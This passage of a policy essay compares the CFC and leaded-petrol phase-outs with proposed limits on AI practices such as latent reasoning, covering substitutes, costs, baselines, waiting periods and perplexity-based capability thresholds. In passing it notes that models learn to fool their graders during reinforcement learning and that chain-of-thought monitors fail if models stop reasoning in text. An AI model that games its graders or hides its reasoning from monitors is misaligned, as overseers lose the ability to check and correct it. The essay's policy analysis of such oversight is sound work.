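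If that finding holds, a developer could obey a ban on candidates (a) and (b) and still make its models harder to oversee each year just by making them more capable. Only a rule on results would cover this case. Such a rule would limit capability until monitoring caught up, as one participant in the forum discussion noted with approval. A government that adds a results rule as a backstop should expect developers to recognize this and oppose the rule much more strongly than the list of methods.

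## Checking that a substitute exists and what it costs

How hard developers fight a rule will depend largely on what they can use instead. Historians of the ozone treaty disagree about whether substitutes appeared before or after governments set a date, although people often cite the treaty as evidence that setting a date leads to substitutes.

### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that DuPont backed regulation because it had a replacement for its CFCs to sell. The company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. On this view, governments should develop alternatives before regulating.

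In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the Montreal Protocol, calls the idea that alternatives to CFCs were ready "simply erroneous". He agrees that in the 1970s any competent chemist could have named a couple of dozen plausible replacements. But DuPont reported in 1979 that they all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation faded soon after, DuPont and its rivals stopped the research. Parson says the crucial advances all came after governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs.

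Patent records mostly support Parson. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 per cent. A second statistical method gave smaller rises of 135 and 180 per cent. Patents climbed gradually over several years, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them right after the signing.

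Dugoua also found no such rise after the United States and a few other countries banned CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays, so the bans gave nobody a reason to work on the harder problem of replacing CFC refrigerants.

The two accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. Chemists had the substitute molecule in the 1970s, but nobody had a cheap way to make it in bulk, full toxicity results, or equipment designed for it. No company would pay for that work while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. A short list of credible candidates probably helped governments agree, and a binding date then gave companies a reason to turn them into products.

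### DuPont's change of position

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont's CFC business had earned little since the late 1970s because the collapse of the American spray-can market had left producers with too much capacity. In June 1986 two of its staff began a review, which concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone. By September the company publicly supported international limits. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, in a market that few rivals had the skill to enter. Customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs.

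DuPont still preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten that the EPA proposed, and told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis", according to Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and its first HFC products went on sale in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. Carmakers soon chose HFC-134a for air conditioning.

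In January 1990 the company testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted on the campaign site Cry Wolf Project). By 1991, with its substitutes nearly ready, its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. American production of CFCs ended at the close of 1995.

Regulators should therefore expect a producer's view of what is feasible to reflect its commercial position. An AI company that has built its products around latent reasoning will probably consider readable reasoning less practical than a competitor that hasn't would. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for such differences within an industry, because the companies that stand to gain from a rule can become allies.

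### The treaty's technical panels

The treaty's parties needed someone other than CFC producers to judge which cuts were feasible. In 1979, two American studies based on industry surveys and interviews had estimated the most that US CFC use could be cut at any price. One put it at 25 per cent and the other at 50. Parson explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the treaty instead used a technology panel, formed in 1988, which drew its experts mostly from companies that used CFCs and at first excluded those that made them. The panel grouped its experts by use, so that refrigeration engineers judged refrigerants and electronics engineers judged solvents.

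Companies sent capable people because the agreed 50 per cent cut already threatened their supplies, and pooling expertise was the quickest way to prepare. The panel's members knew enough to challenge one another's claims, and their employers had different interests in what it concluded. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) gives the panel's first results.

| Use | The panel's judgement in 1989 |
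|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning (25% of CFC use) | New designs possible in many areas; up to 15–20 years to upgrade or replace existing equipment |
| Foams (25%) | A cut of 60–70% by 1993 and almost complete phase-out by 1995, mostly using new HCFCs |
| Solvents (16%) | Complete phase-out by 2000, with many alternatives, including water |
| Spray cans | Phase-out already possible, except for some medical and minor uses |
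| Halons in fire extinguishers | No equivalent chemical; a cut of 50–60% by 1997 by saving them for essential uses |

The panel concluded that the world could cut CFC use by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. It expected HFCs and HCFCs to take only 40 per cent of the old market, and different products or processes to take the rest. Electronics companies, for example, soon cleaned circuit boards with water or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to develop a new solvent. Anyone who had looked only for another gas would have missed most of the substitutes. Parson reports that the panel's later judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

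An AI panel could also assess substitutes separately for each use. Requiring readable reasoning may barely reduce the performance of a coding assistant that works for hours, but may greatly reduce that of a robot that has to react in a fraction of a second. Panel members would be harder to find. A hospital or bank can judge whether a model does the work it needs, but only a few AI companies know how much performance a training method adds, and they treat this as a trade secret. Parson warns that experts withhold information when a panel's findings could determine whether their own company's technology succeeds or fails.

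### Predicted and actual costs

Forecasts of the cost of ending CFCs varied widely. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost at about $2 billion a year for the United States. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic of the phase-out, predicted $44.5 to $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling equipment alone.

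The American Prospect collected cases in 1997 in which early cost estimates had been too high. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to cost $3.55 per kilogram, but by 1993 the estimate for complete elimination was $2.45. Carmakers predicted in 1993 that phasing out CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but four years later the estimated actual cost was $40 to $400. Nortel, a telecommunications company, spent $1 million to replace CFCs in its cleaning process and saved $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal.

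But the $2.45 was an estimate made before the phase-out was complete. Hammitt's *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000) used market prices instead. As supplies shrink, a chemical's price shows how much its remaining users will pay to avoid switching. By this measure, cost predictions from 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. Predictions from August 1988 seem to have been too low, so economists may have overcorrected.

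*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12, often because the rule cut less pollution than expected, and underestimated that of six. For rules from the two main American agencies, regulators underestimated the cost per unit of pollution cut about as often as they overestimated it. This pattern of overestimation is much weaker than advocates of regulation tend to claim, and it does not guarantee that an AI phase-out would be cheap.

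CFC users could also absorb a more expensive substitute more easily than AI developers can, because refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. If it makes up 1 per cent of that price, a fivefold increase in its cost adds only 4 per cent. Computing is one of the largest costs of running an AI model, so a method that needs three times as much computing could nearly triple the cost of each answer.

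### Octane without lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. As the flame crosses the cylinder, the unburned mixture ahead of it gets hotter and denser, and with poor fuel it explodes on its own. This explosion, called knock, wastes power and can wreck a piston. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. With higher-octane fuel, engineers can compress the mixture more and get more work from each litre. Tetraethyl lead breaks down in the heat into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause knock. Adding less than a gram of lead per litre raised the octane number by several points at very little cost.

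Refiners could raise octane without lead by passing low-octane ingredients over a catalyst to turn them into ring-shaped molecules such as toluene, joining small molecules into branched ones, or blending in alcohols and ethers. Carmakers also reduced the need for high octane. General Motors lowered the compression in its 1971 engines so that they could run on unleaded fuel, though this reduced their power somewhat. Some of the replacements for lead were also harmful. Benzene, another ring-shaped molecule, causes leukaemia, and the ether MTBE leaked from storage tanks into American groundwater until many states banned it.

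The catalytic converter created a large market for unleaded petrol. Converters contain platinum and similar metals, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats these metals, and a few tankfuls of leaded petrol can ruin a converter. The EPA therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, just before the first cars with converters arrived. Those cars had narrow filler necks that kept out the nozzles on leaded pumps. Leaded sales then fell as drivers scrapped their old cars. But leaded petrol was still a few cents cheaper, and by the early 1980s more than one in ten owners of cars with converters were using it.

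In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead remaining in petrol by about 90 per cent. It forecast that this would cost refiners roughly $600 million a year, less than a cent per gallon of petrol sold, and that the benefits would be many times larger. In other countries, removing lead generally added one or two US cents to the cost of a litre. Valve wear in older engines, which critics had warned about, turned out to be rare in ordinary driving. Freeman's *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I* compares the benefits and costs of American environmental laws and lists the removal of lead among the winners.

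Catalytic converters created demand for unleaded petrol because leaded petrol ruins them. Monitoring software might similarly create demand for AI models with readable reasoning, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought stops working if the model stops reasoning in text. If the law required hospitals and banks to run such a monitor on their AI agents, developers would have to offer models that reason in text, whatever they thought of the risks of latent reasoning.

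### What readable reasoning costs

In AI, a substitute is a method that gives most of the same performance without the listed harm. Switching to it may reduce performance, require more compute or cause delays. If a phase-out lists grading the chain of thought, developers can grade only the final result. If it lists latent reasoning, they can keep using a written chain of thought, as most models already do. Because this substitute already exists, companies would mainly give up a future improvement.

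An inspector would still have to check that the written reasoning is useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring its legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. Fluent reasoning that omits the decisive step is legible but has poor coverage.

Few published studies measure how much performance a model loses when it is trained to write readable reasoning, and those that do cover only parts of the question. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check. It was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language and reported a slight loss of performance. In both cases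 the developers scored the written reasoning, so a ban on grading the chain of thought could rule out some ways of keeping it readable.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to measuring how much extra compute a substitute would need. They found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more compute overall. None of these three results compares a text-based model with a latent-reasoning model of equal ability, the comparison a regulator would most want.

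In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable a "monitorability tax" and ask who would bear it. The developer would bear it, while much of the benefit would go to the public. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that every company did so. Companies might accept a small tax voluntarily, but a large one would probably require national law or a treaty.

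Nobody knows how large latent reasoning's efficiency advantage will be. In an informal poll of technical AI safety people for the IAPS report, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, but the answers varied hugely.

A designer can convert a compute penalty into a rough delay. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, the estimate MIRI cites for its proposed treaty. A company whose permitted method needs k times as much compute is then behind by

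delay in years = log k / log 3.

A penalty of 20 per cent (k = 1.2) delays developers by about two months, a threefold penalty by a year, and a tenfold penalty by 2.1 years. This assumes that the penalty stays constant and that readable methods improve as fast as the others. Competitors might accept a delay of two months for the sake of safety, but probably no voluntary agreement could survive a delay of two years. A large penalty would also make a collapse of the limit more dangerous, because developers could all adopt the forbidden designs at once and capabilities could jump.

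### Reading a model's internal states

Some interpretability researchers, who study what a model is doing from its internal numbers, think limits on latent reasoning are a dead end. They point out that even an ordinary transformer does a lot of calculation that never appears in its text, and that a model's written reasoning may not match the real causes of its answer. They conclude that overseers will have to learn to read internal states anyway. If overseers succeed, latent reasoning might be no harder to oversee than text, and a phase-out would have brought little benefit to outweigh its drawbacks.

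This is a good argument for funding interpretability, but the tools are not ready. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models while they run, calls monitoring internal states "research-stage". By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already show customers some form of their models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. Even people who favour interpretability doubt that today's tools will be enough. A phase-out could lift the limit once monitors catch as much misbehaviour from internal states as they do from text.

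### Capabilities that have no substitute

Chemists could replace CFCs because different features of the molecule caused the benefit and the harm. Chlorine destroyed ozone, but a similar molecule with hydrogen in its place could still cool a refrigerator. The benefits and harms of many AI practices may be separable in the same way, since customers want a good answer and mostly don't care whether the model reasoned in text to reach it. Some capabilities, though, are dangerous and valuable for the same reason, so no substitute can remove the danger and keep the value.

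Developers can remove only some dangerous biological knowledge from a model without making it much less useful. A model that can explain why a virus culture died is useful to a vaccine laboratory and to an attacker for the same reason, so a developer can't remove the danger without losing the benefit. But few people have a peaceful use for instructions on making a particular pathogen spread more easily, and developers can leave such material out of the training data with little loss to most users. This filtering can work on present models, but it will probably become less effective as they improve, because a model that understands enough biology may be able to work out the missing steps.

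Automated AI research is even harder to replace. Companies want it because it would produce better models sooner, which is also why critics fear it. A substitute that worked just as fast would carry the same danger. If developers relied on people and older models instead, they might reach the same results later, and in this case the delay is the benefit. Using the new models only for safety research would not solve the problem, because designing and interpreting experiments takes much the same skill whatever the subject.

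An older, well-studied model could do much of a new model's work with less risk of passing hidden faults to the next model. The company could measure how many months the substitution would add to development.

In 1989 experts found no chemical equivalent to halons, but by 1993 they judged a phase-out feasible by 1994. Building owners wanted protection from fire, which they could get in other ways and which was never the source of the harm. The halon case therefore offers less hope when the capability people want is itself harmful. A government that phases out a capability with no substitute has to count the lost benefits against the phase-out.

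## Setting the baseline, the steps and the deadlines

In 1987, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had to choose dates for cutting CFCs before anyone was selling a good replacement for them in most refrigerators. They chose cautiously, and governments moved the dates earlier twice in the next five years.

### The CFC schedule and its revisions

Each control step below gives the most CFCs a country could use in a year, as a percentage of its baseline.

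| Agreement | Baseline | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 1986 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1986 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Developing countries, final schedule | Average of 1995–97 | 100% from July 1999, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007, zero from 2010 |

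The 1987 schedule began with a freeze, which cost producers little but forced every government to start counting its CFCs before the cuts came. The negotiators made the last cut automatic. Governments could cancel it only with a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of the world's CFC use, so a few large producers could not stop it by refusing to agree.

The technology panel's 1989 findings came before the London meeting, and the first HFC products came before Copenhagen. Each time, governments seem to have committed to roughly what their experts already thought possible. That gave companies a firm deadline and required little that nobody yet knew how to do.

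The treaty let developing countries that used little of these chemicals phase them out ten years later than developed countries. The parties meeting in Copenhagen brought the final date forward for developed countries but not for developing ones, so the gap grew to 14 years, and CFC production in China and India rose in the meantime. Even a two-year gap would be hard to defend for an AI practice, because a company can move a training run abroad far more easily than a chemical plant.

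### One country's allowance

The treaty defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

This is simpler than tracking what people use, because officials can count the gas at factories and ports without knowing which refrigerators it went into. A tonne that one member country sells to another comes off the seller's total and goes onto the buyer's, so it counts once.

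A country that made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000 would have a baseline of 100,000 + 10,000 − 30,000 = 80,000 tonnes, with every figure weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The two schedules would then allow it the following amounts:

| Year | Under the 1987 schedule | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 80,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
| 1994 | 64,000 | 20,000 |
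| 1996 | 64,000 | 0 |
| 1999 | 40,000 | 0 |

From 1994 to 1999, the original schedule would have let this country use 348,000 tonnes. The revised schedule allowed 40,000, nearly 90% less, even though their end dates look only a few years apart. When every tonne adds to the harm, the early steps matter as much as the end date.

The country could meet its 1994 limit by making 25,000 tonnes, importing 3,000 and exporting 8,000. It could not make 60,000 tonnes and export 40,000, because the treaty also limits production. The production limits are the same percentages of 1986 output, plus a small extra amount for supplying developing countries.

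An AI rule would need something like the import term. If a law covers only domestic training, a company can use the listed practice in another country and bring the finished model back as a file.

### Adjustments and amendments

Governments could tighten the CFC limits so quickly because the treaty lets them do it by *adjustment*, which no parliament has to ratify. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. Governments try to agree by consensus and may vote if they can't, and the result binds every member about six months after formal notice. Adding something new, such as another chemical, requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

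The London meeting moved the CFC dates earlier through an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. It also set limits on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents the treaty had not covered. Those limits needed an amendment, which came into force in August 1992. HFCs also needed an amendment, and 23 members have still not ratified it ten years after its adoption.

A drafter can decide in advance which later changes will count as adjustments. For AI, these should probably include changes to the numerical limits and the counting rules, while adding a new practice to the list would need fresh consent. The ozone treaty's timetable would be too slow for AI, because its members meet once a year and then wait another six months, and several new models could appear in that time. The alternative is a standing body that can tighten a limit within weeks. Governments will hesitate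 to give a body that power, but they might accept it if the body could only tighten limits, and only within a stated range.

### Trading and banking lead

When the EPA cut the lead in American petrol, it let refiners decide among themselves who would cut first. It limited the average amount of lead per gallon of leaded petrol over three months.

| From | Grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol |
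|---|---|
| November 1982 | 1.10 |
| July 1985 | 0.50 |
| January 1986 | 0.10 |

Before 1982, large refiners had to meet an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, including unleaded. That limit grew weaker as unleaded sales rose. If half of a refiner's petrol was unleaded, each leaded gallon could contain 1 gram, and if three-quarters was unleaded, each could contain 2. An AI rule that capped a listed practice as a share of all training would have the same weakness, since a developer could comply by doing more of other kinds of training.

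Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter of 1984. Under a limit of 1.10 grams a gallon, each may use 110 million grams of lead. Refinery A has modern equipment and needs 70 million grams to reach the required octane, while Refinery B is old and needs 150 million. A sells B the right to use its spare 40 million grams, and together they still use 220 million, their combined limit.

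If avoiding each gram costs A 1 cent and B 4 cents, A spends $400,000 on the cut, while B would have spent $1.6 million. The trade saves $1.2 million with no extra lead, and how the refineries share the saving depends on the price.

During 1985 the EPA also let refiners bank lead rights, which they could use or sell until the end of 1987. If refiner A had saved its 40 million grams from a quarter in early 1985, it could have added them to its 10 million for a quarter in 1986 and used 0.50 grams a gallon when the limit was 0.10. Banking rewarded refiners who cut early and gave slower ones more time, but it also let petrol in 1986 and 1987 contain more lead on average than the limit.

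The EPA forecast that banking would save refiners roughly $200 million in all. Economists often repeat a larger figure for the whole scheme, about $250 million a year, or a fifth of the cost. Both figures come from forecasts made when the EPA wrote the rule, not from measurements of what refiners saved. Some refiners sold rights they had never earned.

Trading worked because a gram of lead did about the same harm whichever refinery added it. Most AI practices that might be phased out lack this property. If ten companies may each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and one buys the other nine allowances, total compute stays the same, but the buyer can train one model with ten times as much, which a compute cap is meant to prevent. Banking would be worse, since a company could save its allowances for years and then use them all on a single run. A regulator could still allow trade in the *number* of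 permitted runs, provided every run stayed under the same cap.

### Baselines set in future years

The CFC baseline for developed countries was 1986, a year that had already ended when they signed, so they could not raise their baseline by using more. The baseline years for developing countries were still eight to ten years away, and the negotiators limited the temptation to use more by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms a person.

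In the Kigali Amendment, governments again used future years for developing countries.

| Group | Years that set the HFC baseline | First limit | Last limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut, 2019 | 85% cut, 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze, 2024 | 80% cut, 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran and some Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze, 2028 | 85% cut, 2047 |

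They did this because many of these countries used little air conditioning in 2016, and a baseline from past years would have held them to that level. Each country's baseline also includes a share of its old HCFC allowance, because HFCs were replacing those gases.

But a country in the second group knew from October 2016 that whatever it used in 2020 to 2022 would set its limits for decades. An extra tonne in one of those years adds a third of a tonne to the average. The country may then use all of that third each year from 2024 to 2028, 90 per cent of it for the next six years, 70 per cent for five years and 50 per cent for another five. Up to 2044 this adds up to

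⅓ × (5 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5) = ⅓ × 16.4 ≈ 5.5 tonnes.

One extra tonne in a baseline year therefore added more than five tonnes to later allowances. Chinese manufacturers expected their government to allocate quotas by past output, so they expanded production in the three baseline years and sold some gases below cost.

Ten years on, almost all countries have met their first targets, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without the agreement, emissions of HFCs would have nearly tripled, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The secretariat also notes that production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, a year before their first limit took effect and the first year after the largest group's baseline period ended. This timing would be expected if manufacturers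 had been inflating their baselines, though other things may have contributed. The first target was also easy for these countries to meet, because it only froze production and consumption at a generous baseline.

An AI agreement with a future baseline would probably do more damage. If negotiators announced in 2027 that each company's limit would depend on the compute it used in 2028, every company would have a reason to train as much as it could in 2028. Negotiators could instead use a year before the talks began, but the companies that were largest then would keep their advantage, and a new company would have no allowance at all. A fixed limit that applies to everyone, as in the lead rules, would avoid both problems because it needs no baseline. It could be a maximum number of operations per run or a maximum serial depth.

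### How a calendar schedule can be overtaken

The two CFC cuts in the 1987 schedule were five years apart. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, nine AI models in turn set a new top score on the research group Epoch AI's combined index of capability tests, about one every six weeks. At that rate, more than forty models would set new records between two steps five years apart.

A drafter could respond by putting the steps closer together, but would still have to guess how fast models will improve. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that show how wrong such a guess can be. They give the *perplexity* of its models after pretraining, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For n tokens,

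log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the logs to base 2 are −1, −2 and −3, so log-perplexity is 2. Perplexity is then 2² = 4, which means the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

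*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The analysis, written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Suppose a drafter in late 2025 had wanted new safeguards in place before log-perplexity fell another 0.11. At the old rate, that fall would have taken five years, so a deadline at the end of 2030 would have looked safe. At the new rate, it takes about eight and a half months, so models would have reached that level in the autumn of 2026, more than four years before the deadline.

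The figures cover only 13 models from one company, tested on a small sample of that company's own code. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less alarming explanation for the break: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and unused computing power took effect at once. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, only that METR should have addressed it. Two other measures of capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests models may differ in how well they use extra output, but calls this a hypothesis.

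If gw is right, the fast rate may not last, but the calendar would still have failed because a drafter in 2025 could not see the backlog building up inside the company. Progress had also sped up before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Instead of a date, a drafter can tie a limit to the time since some event, or to what a model can do.

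| Limit set by | What the developer knows in advance | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The exact deadline | Models improve faster than the drafter expected |
| Elapsed time | How long it must wait after an event, such as the end of training | The wait is too short to matter, or people dispute when it began |
| Capability | Which safeguards it will need, but not when | The test misses the capability, or measures the wrong one |

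### Waiting periods

Anthropic has tried a limit of the second kind on itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. It also proposes a law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, control of the overall pace, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

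Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. No safety incident prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), moving staff to security work helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. In the essay quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But the company chose the delay and will decide when to end it, and outsiders would need its internal plans to know when training would otherwise have started.

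The waiting period is closer to something a law could copy. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei recommends that a law set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

A rough calculation shows how much difference the length makes. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the wait is w days, and work with the old model goes at a fraction r of the speed it would reach with the new one, the next model is late by

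delay = w × (1 − r).

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster than with the old model (r = 0.8) | 3 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast (r = 0.5) | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast (r = 0.1) | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period has the advantage of slowing a developer only a little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and slowing it most when the gains become very large, which is when people worry about a runaway loop. A date fixed in advance can't adapt in this way. METR found in November 2026, as The Straits Times also reports, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. The gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller, so a 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back less than a week per model today.

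A waiting period also limits how often AI systems could build their own successors. Even if designing and training a successor took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Twenty-six rounds is hardly a limit, so the proposed legal range of 60 to 90 days looks like a much stronger defence against a runaway loop than the 14-day trial.

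Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when the waiting period starts. Developers often continue training a model for months after pretraining and use early versions of it internally. If the wait starts when pretraining ends, most of it may pass before the model is any good at research. If it starts when training is complete, the company can delay declaring the model complete while using the unfinished version. A drafter could avoid both problems by forbidding research use of any version until a set time after that version's last training step. Companies would also have an incentive to argue that a model doesn't advance the frontier, so the law would need a test for whether it does.

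### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits of the third kind, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles behind the proposal. Developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where to set that threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

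These limits can loosen, so they are closer to a moratorium than to a phase-out. A drafter could still use such a threshold to trigger phase-out steps, for example by ending a listed practice once any model passes a certain score.

Companies already use capability triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, requires safeguards for any system that reaches the High level, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A higher level, Critical, covers systems that could create new routes to such harm. In August 2026 early evidence suggested that OpenAI's model Astra might have critical abilities in cyber attack, and the company restricted it to more secure research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. But researchers used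 more computing power on other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

The trigger took effect quickly, on preliminary evidence, which a fixed schedule could not have done. It also moved most of the activity elsewhere. That shift is acceptable if the danger lies in one model, but a rule meant to slow the whole field would have achieved little.

#### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure for these thresholds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's abilities mostly come from how well it learned to predict text, and that the industry needs a common number to base safety standards on. Better algorithms steadily weaken a compute cap, but a perplexity limit accounts for them because they lower perplexity. It would also address the problem, described earlier, that as pretraining improves, so does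 models' ability to reason without writing anything down.

Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed almost all the progress of those years.

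It could also steer that progress in a bad direction. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. This would be a regrettable substitution, because models learn to fool their graders during reinforcement learning.

Companies could also manipulate their perplexity scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because the log of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Even honest companies divide text into tokens differently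 and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that others could extend. They think a competent third party could build a shared test set, and that egregious cheating would be discovered. But they also suspect that further training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a perplexity limit would need to come with a separate limit on further training from the first day.

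No single number seems adequate as a trigger, and the alternatives have problems too. METR is struggling to make its own tests keep pace with AI models. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A drafter can reduce these problems by combining a trigger with a date. A step might take effect on 1 January 2029, or three months after any covered model passes a stated score, whichever comes first. If the test fails, the date still applies, and if progress is faster than expected, the trigger brings the step forward.

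### Gradual steps or an immediate stop

All of this assumes that ending a practice in steps makes sense, which depends on how the harm varies with the amount of the practice. Each tonne of CFC-12 does about the same damage as the last, so a country that halves its use halves the damage it does, and a slow schedule does some good from the first year.

With a practice that might cause a disaster, what matters is the chance that at least one use goes wrong. If each of n uses independently has a probability p of disaster, that chance is

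1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of disaster per use | 10 uses | 5 uses | 1 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 83% | 30% |

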